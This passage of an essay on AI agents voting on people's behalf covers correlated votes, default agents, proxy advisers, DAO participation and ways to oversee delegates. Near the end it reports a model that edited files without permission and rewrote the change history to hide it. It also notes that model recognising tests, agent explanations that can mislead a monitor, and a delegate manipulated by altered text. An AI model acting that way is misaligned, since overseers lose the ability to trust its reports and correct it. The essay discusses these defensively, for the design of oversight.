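Some of that evidence comes from Habermolt, where agents debate for their users. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were. A program turned each opinion into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and compared the directions of two vectors at a time. Two texts score 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

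| How the opinion came about | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's agent wrote it from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| An agent hosted elsewhere sent it in | 0.747 | 107 |
| The agent first interviewed its user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of these agents had what Low and colleagues call a substantial memory of their user, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. Across 772 opinions, agents with longer memories wrote opinions slightly more like the others in their debate (a rank correlation of 0.15), perhaps because people who tell their agents a lot are more alike.

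Low and colleagues presume that the agents hosted elsewhere run on a wider range of models, and infer that language models in general converge on such topics. If they are right, mixing models is less likely to solve the problem. But if most outside users picked the same popular model, the figure of 0.747 would be weak evidence about how different models behave.

The lower figure for interviews comes from only 33 opinions. The users who gave them had chosen to send their agent into that debate, so they may have had stronger or more unusual views on the subject. A fairer test would interview a random half of the users and have the other half's agents work from memory. Some of the repetition may also come from the prompt, which requires every agent to state a clear position in its first sentence.

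### Do the agents also vote alike?

Similar wording doesn't prove similar votes. "Technical safety governance is urgent" and "Technical safety governance is a distraction" share their first four words but lead to opposite votes. Two agents can also give different reasons and vote the same way. Studies that record votes are a better guide to whether agents vote alike.

In an experiment by Fulay and colleagues, AI models voted on behalf of imaginary Americans. The models' votes moved towards their own default answers when they pursued people's long-term interests. Even when the models only followed people's wishes, 57% to 65% of their votes on contested policies matched the default, depending on the model. We can't tell how much of that match came from the model's own lean, because imaginary people have no votes of their own to compare.

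*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) compared AI models' votes with real ballots. Given people's traits and opinions, the models matched 84.5% of their choices in American presidential elections. In Aarau, where residents chose among many local projects, the match between individual ballots fell to about 6%, yet the lists of winning projects matched about 70% of the time under two proportional voting rules. The voting rule explains much of this agreement, so it is weak evidence that the agents' mistakes cancelled out. Under one of the two rules, called equal shares, cheap projects need few supporters, and 84% of the winners stayed the same even when 80% of the voters abstained. Agents running on one small model, Llama3-8B, did vote alike, because the model kept picking from a limited set of projects.

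How much the votes bunch together also depends on which model the agents use. In the simulated transport referendums in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), GPT-4o agents concentrated their votes on fewer policies than Claude 3.5 agents did.

Giving agents more personal data may help less than hoped. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies of digital twins, each given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented averaged only 0.20. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal data.

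A high rate of agreement with the group's decisions can hide the problem. *DAO-AI* (2025) tested one agent on 3,382 DAO proposals. The agent sided with the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter, which *DAO-AI* treats as a sign that the agent could represent people. But the average voter disagreed with almost a quarter of the outcomes, and most of that disagreement would disappear from the vote count if everybody used this agent.

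### How many independent voters remain?

Suppose that of the 1,000 voters, 400 use agents on one model, 200 use a second model and 100 a third, while 300 vote for themselves. If all the agents on a model always vote together, the electorate consists of three blocks and 300 individuals. A common way to summarise such a mixture is to square each share of the vote, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

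1 / (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 300 × 0.001²) ≈ 4.8

The vote is then as concentrated as one among about five equal voters. If all 1,000 were independent, the same formula would give 1,000. The 300 individuals can still influence the result despite the figure of 4.8, but the largest block is hard to beat. If the individuals split evenly, the 400 agents on the first model win by 550 to 450 even when the agents on both other models vote against them.

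Real cases lie between these extremes, because agents on one model know different things about their principals and will sometimes disagree. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for votes that partly move together. A group of N voters is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two of their votes, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for identical ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 400 agents on the first model are worth about two voters. Applying the formula to each model's agents, and assuming that the models are independent of one another, gives these totals for the whole electorate.

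| Correlation between agents on the same model | Effective voters out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 323 |
| 0.1 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 4.8 |

A correlation of 0.1 is too small to notice when comparing two agents, but it removes more than 95% of the effective voters. *Multi-agent Scaling* measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from a single model to questions with right answers. Correlations between personal agents should be lower because each agent starts from a different person's views, but the table shows that they would have to be far lower to prevent this loss of effective voters.

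People's own votes are correlated too, so 1,000 is an unfair standard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will often agree, even if neither has influenced the other. For agents that represent people, a natural baseline is how their principals would have voted. If 55% of the first model's 400 principals would vote to close the bridge and 75% of their agents do, the model has moved a net 80 votes toward closing it and changed the margin by 160. A city council can act on that number more easily than on a correlation.

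### Inactive voters and default agents

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, developed a related measure for blockchain organisations, called voting-bloc entropy. Counting tokens per account misses people who act together, whether because they share an interest, follow an influential member or have taken the same bribe. Austgen and colleagues therefore first group voters whose interests point the same way on every proposal, and then measure how evenly the votes are spread over the groups. In their simplest version, the score is

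−log₂(share of votes held by the largest bloc)

so a bloc with half the votes gives a score of 1, and a largest bloc with a quarter gives 2. Higher scores mean that power is more dispersed.

Nobody can observe interests directly, so in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimate them from voting histories. To check their method, they compared Uniswap's preliminary polls, which are meant to build agreement, with its final votes. The average score fell from 0.78 in the polls to 0.66 in the final votes, as if the largest bloc had grown from 58% to 63% of the votes. A measure based only on token holdings would have shown no change.

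This practical version works better for AI agents than the original definition. Ada wants the bridge closed and Eva wants it open, so grouping them by interests puts them in different blocs. If a shared model makes both of their agents vote to close it, only the voting history shows that the two votes belong together.

Austgen and colleagues also count everyone who doesn't care enough to vote as a single bloc, which they call the "inactivity whale" after the nickname for very large token holders. Counted this way, delegation can spread power. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people never vote and the other 300 vote independently. The largest bloc has 70% of the votes and the score is 0.5. If the 700 delegate to seven people with different views, the largest bloc shrinks to about 10% and the score rises to 3.3. The benefit disappears if one delegate ends up with as many votes as the inactive bloc had.

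A default agent can be such a delegate. If the organisers give all 700 inactive people the same agent, and it votes the same way for each of them, the largest bloc still has 70% and the score is still 0.5, but the previously silent bloc now votes. Suppose the 300 active voters favour closing the bridge by 200 to 100. Without the default agent, the bridge closes. If the agent opposes the closure, the bridge stays open by 800 to 200, and the active voters couldn't have changed this even by voting unanimously. Voting-bloc entropy therefore can't be the only safeguard, because it gives the same score to 700 people who stay at home and to a single agent that decides the outcome.

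Inactive majorities of this size are common in DAOs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites research that puts average participation at 6.3%. If a default agent voted for everyone else, it would outvote the participants by about 15 to 1.

Defenders of default agents can reply that absence distorts decisions too, since people who don't vote often want different things from those who do. A simulation of Aarau by Majumdar and colleagues gives this some support. AI ballots for voters with little interest in politics restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the full-turnout result than AI ballots for randomly chosen absentees. But these agents had each person's survey answers on projects and politics, while a default agent for someone who has never answered a question can only apply the model's general assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues also limit their proposal to people who want to take part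 but face obstacles, such as poor digital skills, and exclude those who abstain deliberately.

### Investors who follow the same adviser

Large investors have depended on a few common sources of advice for decades. Funds must vote on thousands of company proposals a year, and many pay a proxy adviser to research the proposals and recommend how to vote. Two firms dominate the American market. According to Shu's *The proxy advisory industry*, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) advised on 48% of the assets covered by such advice in 2021, and Glass Lewis on 42%.

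Some funds follow the advice automatically, which is known as robo-voting. Shu (2020), in *Proxy Advice Industry and Its Growing Influence*, estimates that the share of ISS customers who did so rose from 12% in 2006 to 23% in 2017. According to a summary of a report by the law professor Paul Rose, the practice declined after new guidance in 2019, but robo-voters still managed more than $5 trillion in 2020. Rose counted 114 institutional investors that agreed with one of the two firms at least 99.5% of the time, according to Lux, Choe and Terry (2026) in *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors*. About 95% of the items were routine ones on which nearly everyone agrees. Even if all the disagreements fell on the contested 5%, these investors still followed their adviser on at least nine in ten of those items.

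Agreement alone doesn't prove influence, because an adviser and its clients may spot the same bad proposal. Shu compared clients with other investors voting on the same proposal. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely to vote against that director. For Glass Lewis, the difference was 13 points. Clients may have chosen an adviser who shared their views, but that is a weaker explanation for what Shu found among funds that bought advice from both firms. Those that voted through ISS's software agreed with ISS 13 points more often, and those that used Glass Lewis's software agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. These funds had both sets of advice, so the convenience of the software probably made the difference. An AI agent that comes with somebody's phone would have the same advantage of convenience.

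The largest managers, which can afford their own research, are more independent. Lux and colleagues report that ISS supported more than 70% of shareholder proposals in 2016 and 2017, while four of the largest managers supported between 14% and 33%. A block of automatic followers can still decide a close vote, and nearly a quarter of shareholder proposals in recent years were decided by a margin of 10% or less.

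Such a block also gives outsiders a reason to influence the adviser. Matsusaka and Shu (2022) studied votes from 2004 to 2017 and found that ISS's advice more often than not moved funds' votes away from those of informed funds, while Glass Lewis's advice generally moved them closer. They also found suggestive evidence that ISS slanted its advice under pressure from socially responsible investors, who wanted the robo-voters' votes. Anyone who could shift the leanings of a popular AI model would gain votes in the same way.

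The advisers are easier to correct than a model in one respect. They publish their policies and recommendations before the vote, so a company can object. AtriCure objected in 2024 when Glass Lewis opposed its plan to limit officers' legal liability, which ISS supported. Shu also finds that advisers are more likely to change their recommendations after many investors have voted against them. If people's agents vote for them every time, a model's provider never sees that kind of disagreement.

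JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, which together manage more than $7 trillion, announced in January 2026 that they would replace outside advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis with their own AI-driven systems. If several managers build their systems on the same model, they will again rely on a shared source of advice, but this time the recommendations won't be public.

### Making agents less dependent on one model

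Interviews on the topic address the problem directly, because they leave the model fewer gaps to fill. But they take the principal's time on every question, and Habermolt's 33 opinions are weak evidence that they work. For questions that recur, learning from past votes may take less of the principal's time. In the simulations of *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025), delegates learned from each absent voter's own earlier votes, and the results came closer to those of full turnout as the delegates had more rounds to learn from. A scheme could reserve interviews for important votes and for subjects on which the agent has no record of its principal.

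It also helps if agents vote before they read what other agents think. *POIROT* (2026) had groups of agents vote on which of them had caused a failure. When they voted separately, they were unanimous in 0% to 39% of cases, depending on the model and the test. After reading each other's self-assessments, they were unanimous in 30% to 79%. In one test, the share of individual votes that were correct rose from 20% to 36%, but the group's answer did not improve. Habermolt's agents can read all the opinions in a debate before they rank the statements, so the platform could record a ranking before they read the opinions and show how much it changed afterwards.

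Fulay and colleagues recommend models that investors can adapt to different philosophies, but how much a choice of models helps depends on how independent the models are. If the 700 agents in the example were split equally among ten independent models, the number of effective voters would rise from 4.8 to about 20. But if votes from different models correlated at 0.5, the number would fall to 3.7, fewer than with three independent models.

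Nobody knows how often agents on different models would cast the same vote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 yes-or-no questions. But the errors are forecasts minus outcomes, and all three models faced the same outcomes, so their errors would correlate even if their forecasts were unrelated. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the events happen. Their errors would correlate at 0.86. The reported correlations are therefore little help in estimating how often the agents would vote alike.

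Choice also helps only if people use it, and only 2% of eligible investors used it in Vanguard's pilot. Glass Lewis will stop issuing one standard set of recommendations in 2027 and tailor its advice to each client, while ISS already ran about 480 customised policies in 2025. Lux and colleagues doubt that this will produce real variety if clients without the means to design a policy stay with a default. A choice of models is still worth having because an outage or a faulty update would then affect only some of the agents.

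Refusing to assign a universal default is easier and more certain. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (2026) describes a system in which each voter names their own default delegate, who receives the vote only if the voter doesn't cast it. Ada could name Ben, and Eva could name an agent she has tested. Someone who names nobody should count as absent, because an uncast vote doesn't add to anyone's bloc. But this doesn't help people who want to take part and can't, so a scheme should also offer to help them set up their own agents.

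The voting rule can also limit the damage in budget votes. Under a simple majority, a bloc of 51% of voters can decide how to spend all the money. The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters' parts cover the cost, so a bloc of 40% controls about 40% of the money.

The organisers cannot tell from these measures whether a model has a lean, so they should also publish votes by model. After each vote, they would report how many votes the agents on each model cast, how those votes divided, and how the votes of people who voted for themselves divided. The users of one model may differ from everyone else, so the organisers should also ask a random sample of those users to answer the question before seeing their agent's vote. A sample of 100 is accurate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to detect the 20-point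 lean in the bridge example. Detecting a five-point lean would require a sample several times larger.

Publishing how each model's agents voted requires operators to declare which model their agents use. American funds must disclose their votes but not their adviser, so Shu had to infer each fund's adviser from the formatting of its regulatory filings. AI agents may leave no such clue. If only three people use a model, publishing that all three of their agents voted yes would reveal each person's vote, so the organisers should combine small groups. They could also use these figures to limit the share of votes that agents on one model may cast. *Toward Web 4.0* proposes a limit on the voting power of AI agents as a whole, but notes that no DAO enforces one.

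## Keeping people informed and attentive

Publishing how each model's agents voted helps only if somebody reads the figures. Ada delegated because she had little time, so a scheme that relies on her studying reports probably won't work for her. DAOs provide the largest record of how attentive people are when they can vote, delegate or revoke a delegation at any time.

### Participation in DAOs

Hall and Miyazaki (2024), in *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?*, studied 18 DAOs with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, token holders delegated only about 17% of the voting tokens, and delegates voted on about 33% of proposals, so a holder who picked a delegate at random would have gone unrepresented in about two votes out of three. More active delegates received more tokens, so holders seem to have known something about the people they chose.

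As in the Pirate Party, delegations clustered on a few popular people. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, a summary of the study on the website of the investment firm a16z crypto, Hall adds that even the most powerful delegates tended to hold a fairly small share of the tokens in circulation. They looked powerful because few other tokens were used to vote. If only 10% of all tokens are used, a delegate with 5% of all tokens casts half the votes.

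People who had often voted were more likely to delegate than people who had seldom voted. Delegation mostly gave already active members another option, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped it would bring in people who seldom voted.

In *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023), Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues measured participation in 21 DAOs up to January 2023. In these organisations, tokens carry no vote until their holders delegate them, to themselves or someone else. On average, 21% of delegated voting power was used in Uniswap, 32% in Compound and 39% in ENS, which runs a naming service for blockchain addresses. The averages ranged from 11% to 77%.

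Many members apparently don't know the rule about activating their tokens. On an average day, almost 30% of the votes in ENS came from accounts with no voting power.

ENS and Gitcoin, which funds public software projects, gave away tokens but required people to name a delegate when they claimed them. Many of the delegates named this way never took part in votes. Even so, on average about 60% of ENS token holders voted or had a delegate who voted, which Feichtinger and colleagues count in favour of the requirement. The requirement did put more people's tokens to use, but someone who names a delegate while claiming free tokens has little reason to find out what the delegate does, and the 60% includes holders who never checked.

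Some principals do watch how their delegates vote. *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd*, a study of two years of votes in MakerDAO, a lending organisation, found that delegates who cast a higher percentage of correct votes attracted more delegated tokens in the following month. Since voting power there depends on tokens, a few attentive large holders could produce that result even if everyone else ignored the delegates' records.

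### Testing the effect of delegation hubs

Some DAOs have built delegation hubs, web pages where members can compare delegates' positions and voting records and then choose one. To estimate what the hubs achieved, Hall and Miyazaki used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a DAO opens a hub, and the delegated share of its tokens rises from 16% to 22%. Over the same months, the share in similar DAOs without a hub rises from 15% to 17%, perhaps because interest in the whole field has grown. The method subtracts the second change from the first:

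(22 − 16) − (17 − 15) = 4 percentage points

The answer is right only if the DAO with the hub would otherwise have followed the same path as the others.

Hall and Miyazaki found that hubs significantly increased both delegation and voting. In a talk for PolicyEd, Hall put the increase in delegation at roughly 25%. If he meant a relative increase, a DAO with 17% of its tokens delegated would reach about 21%. That is a good result for a web page, but most tokens would still have no delegate. DAOs also choose when to open hubs, and one may recruit new delegates and advertise them in the same month. The estimated effect of the hub would then include the effects of the recruiting and advertising.

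*The Impact of Delegation Mechanism on Governance Participation*, by Liu, Lu and Lu, used the same method to study the introduction of delegation and found that it reduced users' participation in MakerDAO. Both results can be true, because people who delegate may stop voting personally, so fewer users vote even as more tokens are voted. However, the study compared MakerDAO only with Lido, so anything else that happened to either organisation at the time could have affected the result.

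Paying people also increases participation, at least for a while. In *The Effects of Retroactive Rewards on Participating in Online Governance*, Hall found that people who were rewarded for past participation later delegated more, and more often to others instead of to themselves. But a reward for delegating doesn't pay people to check what their delegates do.

### When turnout stops being a warning

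A high participation rate can mislead even without AI. In Strike, one of the 21 DAOs, an average of 62% of the activated voting power took part, the second-highest rate in the group, but a single account cast every vote after the first few proposals. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports average participation of about 64% in a family of DAOs that reward members for participating and let them delegate flexibly. Many of those votes may come from people who set up a delegation once and have not checked on it since.

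*A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) defends votes that come automatically from choices people made earlier. It argues that people delegate so that they don't have to follow each issue, so most votes in a working system should be of this kind. It suggests that about 90% of delegated votes would be automatic, but concedes that no large, mature system exists to provide data.

The defence is fair but incomplete, because Ada still needs some sign that an old choice is no longer a good one. With a human delegate, missed votes are one such sign. If Ben votes on only a third of transport questions, Ada can see that from his participation rate without understanding the questions themselves.

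An AI delegate can vote every time, whether its principal checks its record every week, has forgotten that it exists, or has died. Its turnout therefore doesn't show whether the principal is paying attention. A scheme has to record attention separately, for example by noting when each principal last corrected an instruction or answered a question about a vote.

Hall built an AI delegate for himself and described it in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He liked the idea of a representative that would review the hundredth ballot measure as carefully as the first, but feared that it could let voters stop thinking about politics. The delegate judged a difficult shareholder proposal as he would have. He then took about ten minutes to find a way to reverse its recommendation by tampering with the proposal's text, and concluded that he would not let it vote unsupervised.

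### What people do when an agent asks for approval

The obvious way to supervise an agent is to have it ask before it acts. The best measurements of how people respond come from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands and change files on a user's computer, and for a long time it asked permission each time by default. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

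If 97% of the commands were harmless, a user who read every one would approve 97%, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the research firm running the study replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after they had answered 50 or more requests.

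The testers had no projects to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Part of the decline within sessions may also come from people who click quickly, because they reach their fiftieth request sooner. And Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most requests with the automated checker. Still, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and most approved the command anyway.

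By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as evidence that they were still paying attention but supervising differently. In its view, good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. That is plausible for programmers, who are often at the screen while the agent works and can see when a program fails. Ada has much less to prompt her to interrupt, because a wrong vote produces no error message and she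 could go for years without noticing the mistake.

Another of Anthropic's figures is more encouraging for the design of voting agents. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its single commands. Plans may be wrong more often, but they also come before the work starts and give the user something to disagree with.

An AI delegate could similarly tell Ada every few months how it intends to vote, instead of sending her 200 confirmation requests a year. It might write: "I would support limits on cars unless they add more than ten minutes to your journey, so I would close the bridge but keep the ring road open." If Ada thinks the ring road matters less than this plan implies, she can correct a whole series of votes with one answer.

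### The cost of checking

Even with a good plan, somebody has to check what the agent does. Suppose it makes 200 decisions a year for Ada, and she needs three minutes to read each proposal and judge the agent's vote. Reviewing them all would take her ten hours a year. Many people won't give that much time, and reviewing would use up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

Suppose she instead reviews ten decisions, picked at random, in half an hour. If a share p of the agent's decisions is wrong, the chance that her ten include at least one of the wrong ones is

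1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A year's review has a 65% chance of finding at least one wrong decision if 10% of decisions are wrong, but only an 18% chance if 2% are wrong.

She also has to recognise the errors she reads. If she recognises only half of them, her chances of catching one fall to 40% and 10%. Finding no errors in ten decisions is therefore weak evidence that the agent is faithful, and an app that congratulated her on it would mislead her.

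Ada would learn more from her half hour if the decisions she reviews were better chosen. A second program could look for votes that were close, that affected her directly or that seemed to contradict her instructions, much as Habermolt's weekly email picks out the action most likely to misrepresent the user. But if the agent and the second program rely on the same false assumption about Ada, the program will miss the votes she ought to see. A sensible review would therefore include, say, five decisions that the program selects and five that the voting platform draws at random. The platform should draw them after the votes are cast, so that the agent can't take special care over the ones Ada will read.

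### What many reviewers can find together

A large group can catch errors that one person would miss. Suppose a shared model misjudges questions about air quality, making one decision in 500 wrong. If Ada reviews ten decisions, she has a 2% chance of seeing the fault. If 1,000 users each review ten, together they will see about 20 wrong votes. Even if they recognise and report only half, the organisers receive about ten reports on the same kind of question and can see a pattern that no single user could have noticed.

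The 1,000 users spend 500 hours on this altogether. Reviewing every decision would cost them 10,000.

Pooling reviews finds only the faults that agents share. If Ada's agent misheard her in the interview and recorded that she enjoys long drives, nobody else's review will reveal it. She should therefore spend part of her time reading the agent's notes about her and leave the model's general faults mainly to the group.

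Users may also be tempted to leave the reviewing to others. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) point out that informed voters supply a public good, because everyone benefits from their supervision of politicians, including people who do no supervising. If each user expects the other 999 to review, too few will. Volunteers would also be a poor sample, since people with time and strong opinions would dominate. The organisers could instead draw reviewers at random and pay them, as courts do with jurors.

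Reviewers can take part without revealing their votes. A report that an agent "ignored an instruction about air quality" is enough for the count. An independent body should receive these reports, because the company that runs the agents has an interest in treating each one as an isolated complaint.

### Inspections and alarms

All these methods still rely on ordinary people to check something, and many never will. Those who don't may still be able to control their delegates. Political scientists had the same debate about legislatures and the government agencies to which they delegate. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes scholars who held that expert officials would systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating power to them amounted to giving it up.

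McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) is the best-known reply. It compares two ways the US Congress can supervise an agency. With "police patrols", Congress reads documents, commissions studies and holds hearings, whether or not anything seems wrong. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the information and procedures to complain, and acts when they do. Congress preferred alarms, so a shortage of hearings didn't show that it had stopped supervising.

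Douglas Arnold extended the argument to voters in 1993. Few citizens read their representative's voting record, but a challenger at the next election will search it for anything damaging. Representatives know this and avoid votes that would anger voters who heard about them. Arnold concluded that inattentive citizens control their legislators this way.

Ada's reviews are patrols. A scheme that also uses alarms needs outsiders with a reason to examine the agents. A company that sells a rival agent has the same motive as an electoral challenger, and an asthma charity would want to know whether agents neglect air quality. The possibility of an alarm also gives the company behind an agent a reason to find the agent's faults before a rival does.

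Alarms have their own problems. Cameron and Gordon describe Canice Prendergast's work on officials whose clients complain when refused a benefit but never when given one they shouldn't have. Similarly, a drivers' association would report agents that wrongly voted to close the bridge but not those that wrongly voted to keep it open. It helps to invite reports from groups with opposite interests. A group with extreme views may also complain so often that people stop listening, as later research on judges who use dissenting opinions to alert a higher court suggests.

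Cameron and Gordon conclude that challengers' alarms can be extremely informative, but only if voters can check the evidence with almost no effort. Otherwise the accused politician calls the charge fake, and voters often disregard it.

For AI delegates, this is a reason to alert people to faults in their own agents. Ada can do little with a press release saying that a certain model is biased against clean air, but she can judge a message that shows her own instruction, "Put clean air first", next to her agent's vote to weaken the limits on exhaust fumes. The charity can't write that message because it should not see her instructions. It could, however, describe the suspected fault to the voting platform, which would privately check each affected principal's instructions and notify only those whose agents seem to have made the mistake. This would also reduce false alarms.

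The timing of an alarm matters more here than in Arnold's case. Voters who hear an alarm after a legislator's vote can still remove the legislator at the next election. If the bridge has already closed for good, an alarm about Ada's agent may improve its later votes but can't give her real control over the vote on the bridge. Important decisions therefore need a pause after the provisional result is published and before the final count.

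### When the agent writes its own reports

An alarm depends on accurate information, and the most convenient source is the agent. It can explain clearly why it voted as it did, but it can also make a bad vote sound reasonable. "I opposed the closure because you value a short journey to work" would satisfy most readers, including Ada, even if she had told the agent to put clean air first.

Anthropic faced this problem when it built the automated checker for Claude Code. The checker receives the user's requests and the actions the agent attempts, but not the agent's own account of those actions. The engineers removed that account because it could lead the checker to a bad decision, for example if the agent claimed that the user had already agreed. A version they tested that included the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions was worse at catching cases where the agent had gone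 beyond its instructions.

A scheme also cannot assume that an agent will leave the underlying record unaltered. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* describes a model that edited files without permission and then rewrote the change history to hide the edits.

The voting platform should therefore keep the record, and the agent should not be able to edit it. The platform should number each decision and store the proposal, the vote, and Ada's instructions at the time. If it has recorded 200 votes and the agent's annual report covers 197, Ada can see that three are missing without knowing anything about transport. The agent may add its explanation, but Ada should see her instructions and the vote first.

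A separate checker can compare the two automatically, though it will make mistakes about what an instruction covers. Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the checker had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. "Put clean air first" is similarly open to interpretation. It is unclear, for example, whether it covers a bus depot that cleans up the centre but adds fumes in the suburbs. Cases like this should go to Ada, even if that takes three minutes of her time.

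Organisers could test their alarms the way the research firm tested the programmers. With principals' consent, they could insert a few invented votes into the material for review, each plainly contradicting the instructions, and reveal them afterwards. Half the principals would see the agent's explanation, and the other half would see only the platform's record. If the first group caught fewer of the invented votes, the explanations would be doing harm.

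### Open votes and secret ballots

A record that lets Ada check how her agent voted also lets her prove to somebody else how it voted. A secret ballot prevents such proof, so an employer who demands that she vote against the closure, or a campaign that offers her money to do so, can't find out whether she did.

The developers of LiquidFeedback preferred openness. Interaktive Demokratie's *The Principles of LiquidFeedback* (2014) opens with a remark by the physicist Niels Bohr that secrecy is the best weapon of a dictatorship and openness should be that of a democracy. The argument for openness is persuasive for a delegate who casts other people's votes. Members of a parliament usually vote in public while the people who elect them vote in secret, and a liquid democracy can do the same. Chloe's votes would be public because she casts them for others too, but only Ada would know whom she had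 named as her delegate.

However, openness can distort a delegate's choices. Cameron and Gordon warn of the "wrong kind" of transparency, in which voters see what a politician does but don't learn until much later whether it worked. The politician may then choose a popular measure that they know to be harmful. This hardly matters for an agent that is supposed to follow Ada's wishes, but it matters a good deal for one that is supposed to pursue her interests if the company behind it wants good ratings from users.

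A personal agent is harder to fit into the parliamentary model. It votes only for Ada, so its vote deserves the same secrecy as her own, but she still needs to check it. One solution is to let her privately replace the agent's vote until voting closes and leave the replacement out of the record she can show others. Her employer could then see the record without being sure how she voted, while Ada would know whether she had changed the vote. This fails if the employer has her password or stands beside her until the deadline.

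A citizen could also check the agent without seeing its real votes, by asking it practice questions similar to those on the ballot and comparing its answers with her own. The answers wouldn't prove how the agent actually voted. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and the model that rewrote the change history suspected one in about 29% of the evaluation records. The practice questions would therefore have to look exactly like real ones, so that the agent couldn't tell which would count.

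Neither method stops a buyer from paying for control of Ada's instructions to her agent instead of for a single vote. To buy her vote on 200 questions, a campaign would ordinarily have to persuade her 200 times. With an agent, it could pay her once to paste in a paragraph that would determine every later vote until she removed it. According to PolicyEd's talk, DAO members already buy, sell and lend voting power. A public scheme should at least let Ada change her instructions in private and show an old version to anyone who demands to see them.

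How much secrecy to give up depends on what the vote decides. In an association that advises the council on bus stops, few people would pay for a vote, so a full record of each agent's decisions is worth the loss of secrecy. In a binding election, Ada should check her agent on practice questions and accept that she can't see how it voted.

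## Changing, withdrawing and expiring a delegation

If a check shows that Ada's agent misrepresents her, she can override a single vote, correct the agent's instructions or revoke the delegation, though people rarely revoke delegations.

### How often people change delegates

The largest count comes from Cardano, a blockchain whose token holders have been able to appoint voting representatives since September 2024. Talmon and Elem (2026), in *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, examined all 220,784 accounts that delegated in the system's first eleven months. Of these, 208,160 (94.3%) never changed representative. Cost can't explain much of this, since a change takes one transaction at the ordinary network fee and doesn't lock up tokens.

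The figure somewhat overstates loyalty because it includes people who delegated near the end of the period and had only weeks to change their minds. It also counts accounts, not tokens. If the 12,624 accounts that switched held a lot of tokens, some representatives may have lost much of their voting power even though few accounts left them.

Records from other schemes are less complete. Kling and colleagues plotted the delegations that German Pirate Party members added and removed over time, so members did revoke delegations, but the researchers did not report the total number removed. Messias and Ide counted 119,781 delegate changes in ENS up to June 2025, including first-time delegations. Their map of ENS shows 114,467 delegations, only about 5,300 fewer, so few holders can have changed delegates repeatedly.

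Habermolt's users could correct their agents without dismissing them, but few did. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had posted an opinion had ever revised one, despite the weekly review emails. Yet 18% of all opinions changed at some point, which is a high share for eight users. Agents can also update opinions on their own, so some of these changes may not have come from users.

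### Why so few people switch

People may keep a delegate because they are satisfied, because they aren't paying attention, or because they know of nobody better. Talmon and Elem favour inattention as the explanation. They write that Cardano holders keep their representative even when the representative becomes inactive or disagrees with them, but they give no separate figure for these holders.

The overall rate can't settle the question, as Talmon and Elem's own model of switching shows. When a better representative appears, the chance that a holder switches is

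(1 − s) × g^s

where g is how much better the new representative would match the holder's views, and s is the holder's attachment to the present one. Both run from 0 to 1. With s at 0.9 and g at 0.54, the chance is 5.7%. With s at 0.5 and g at 0.013, it is also 5.7%. Strongly attached people who would gain a great deal from switching therefore switch as rarely as moderately attached people who would gain almost nothing.

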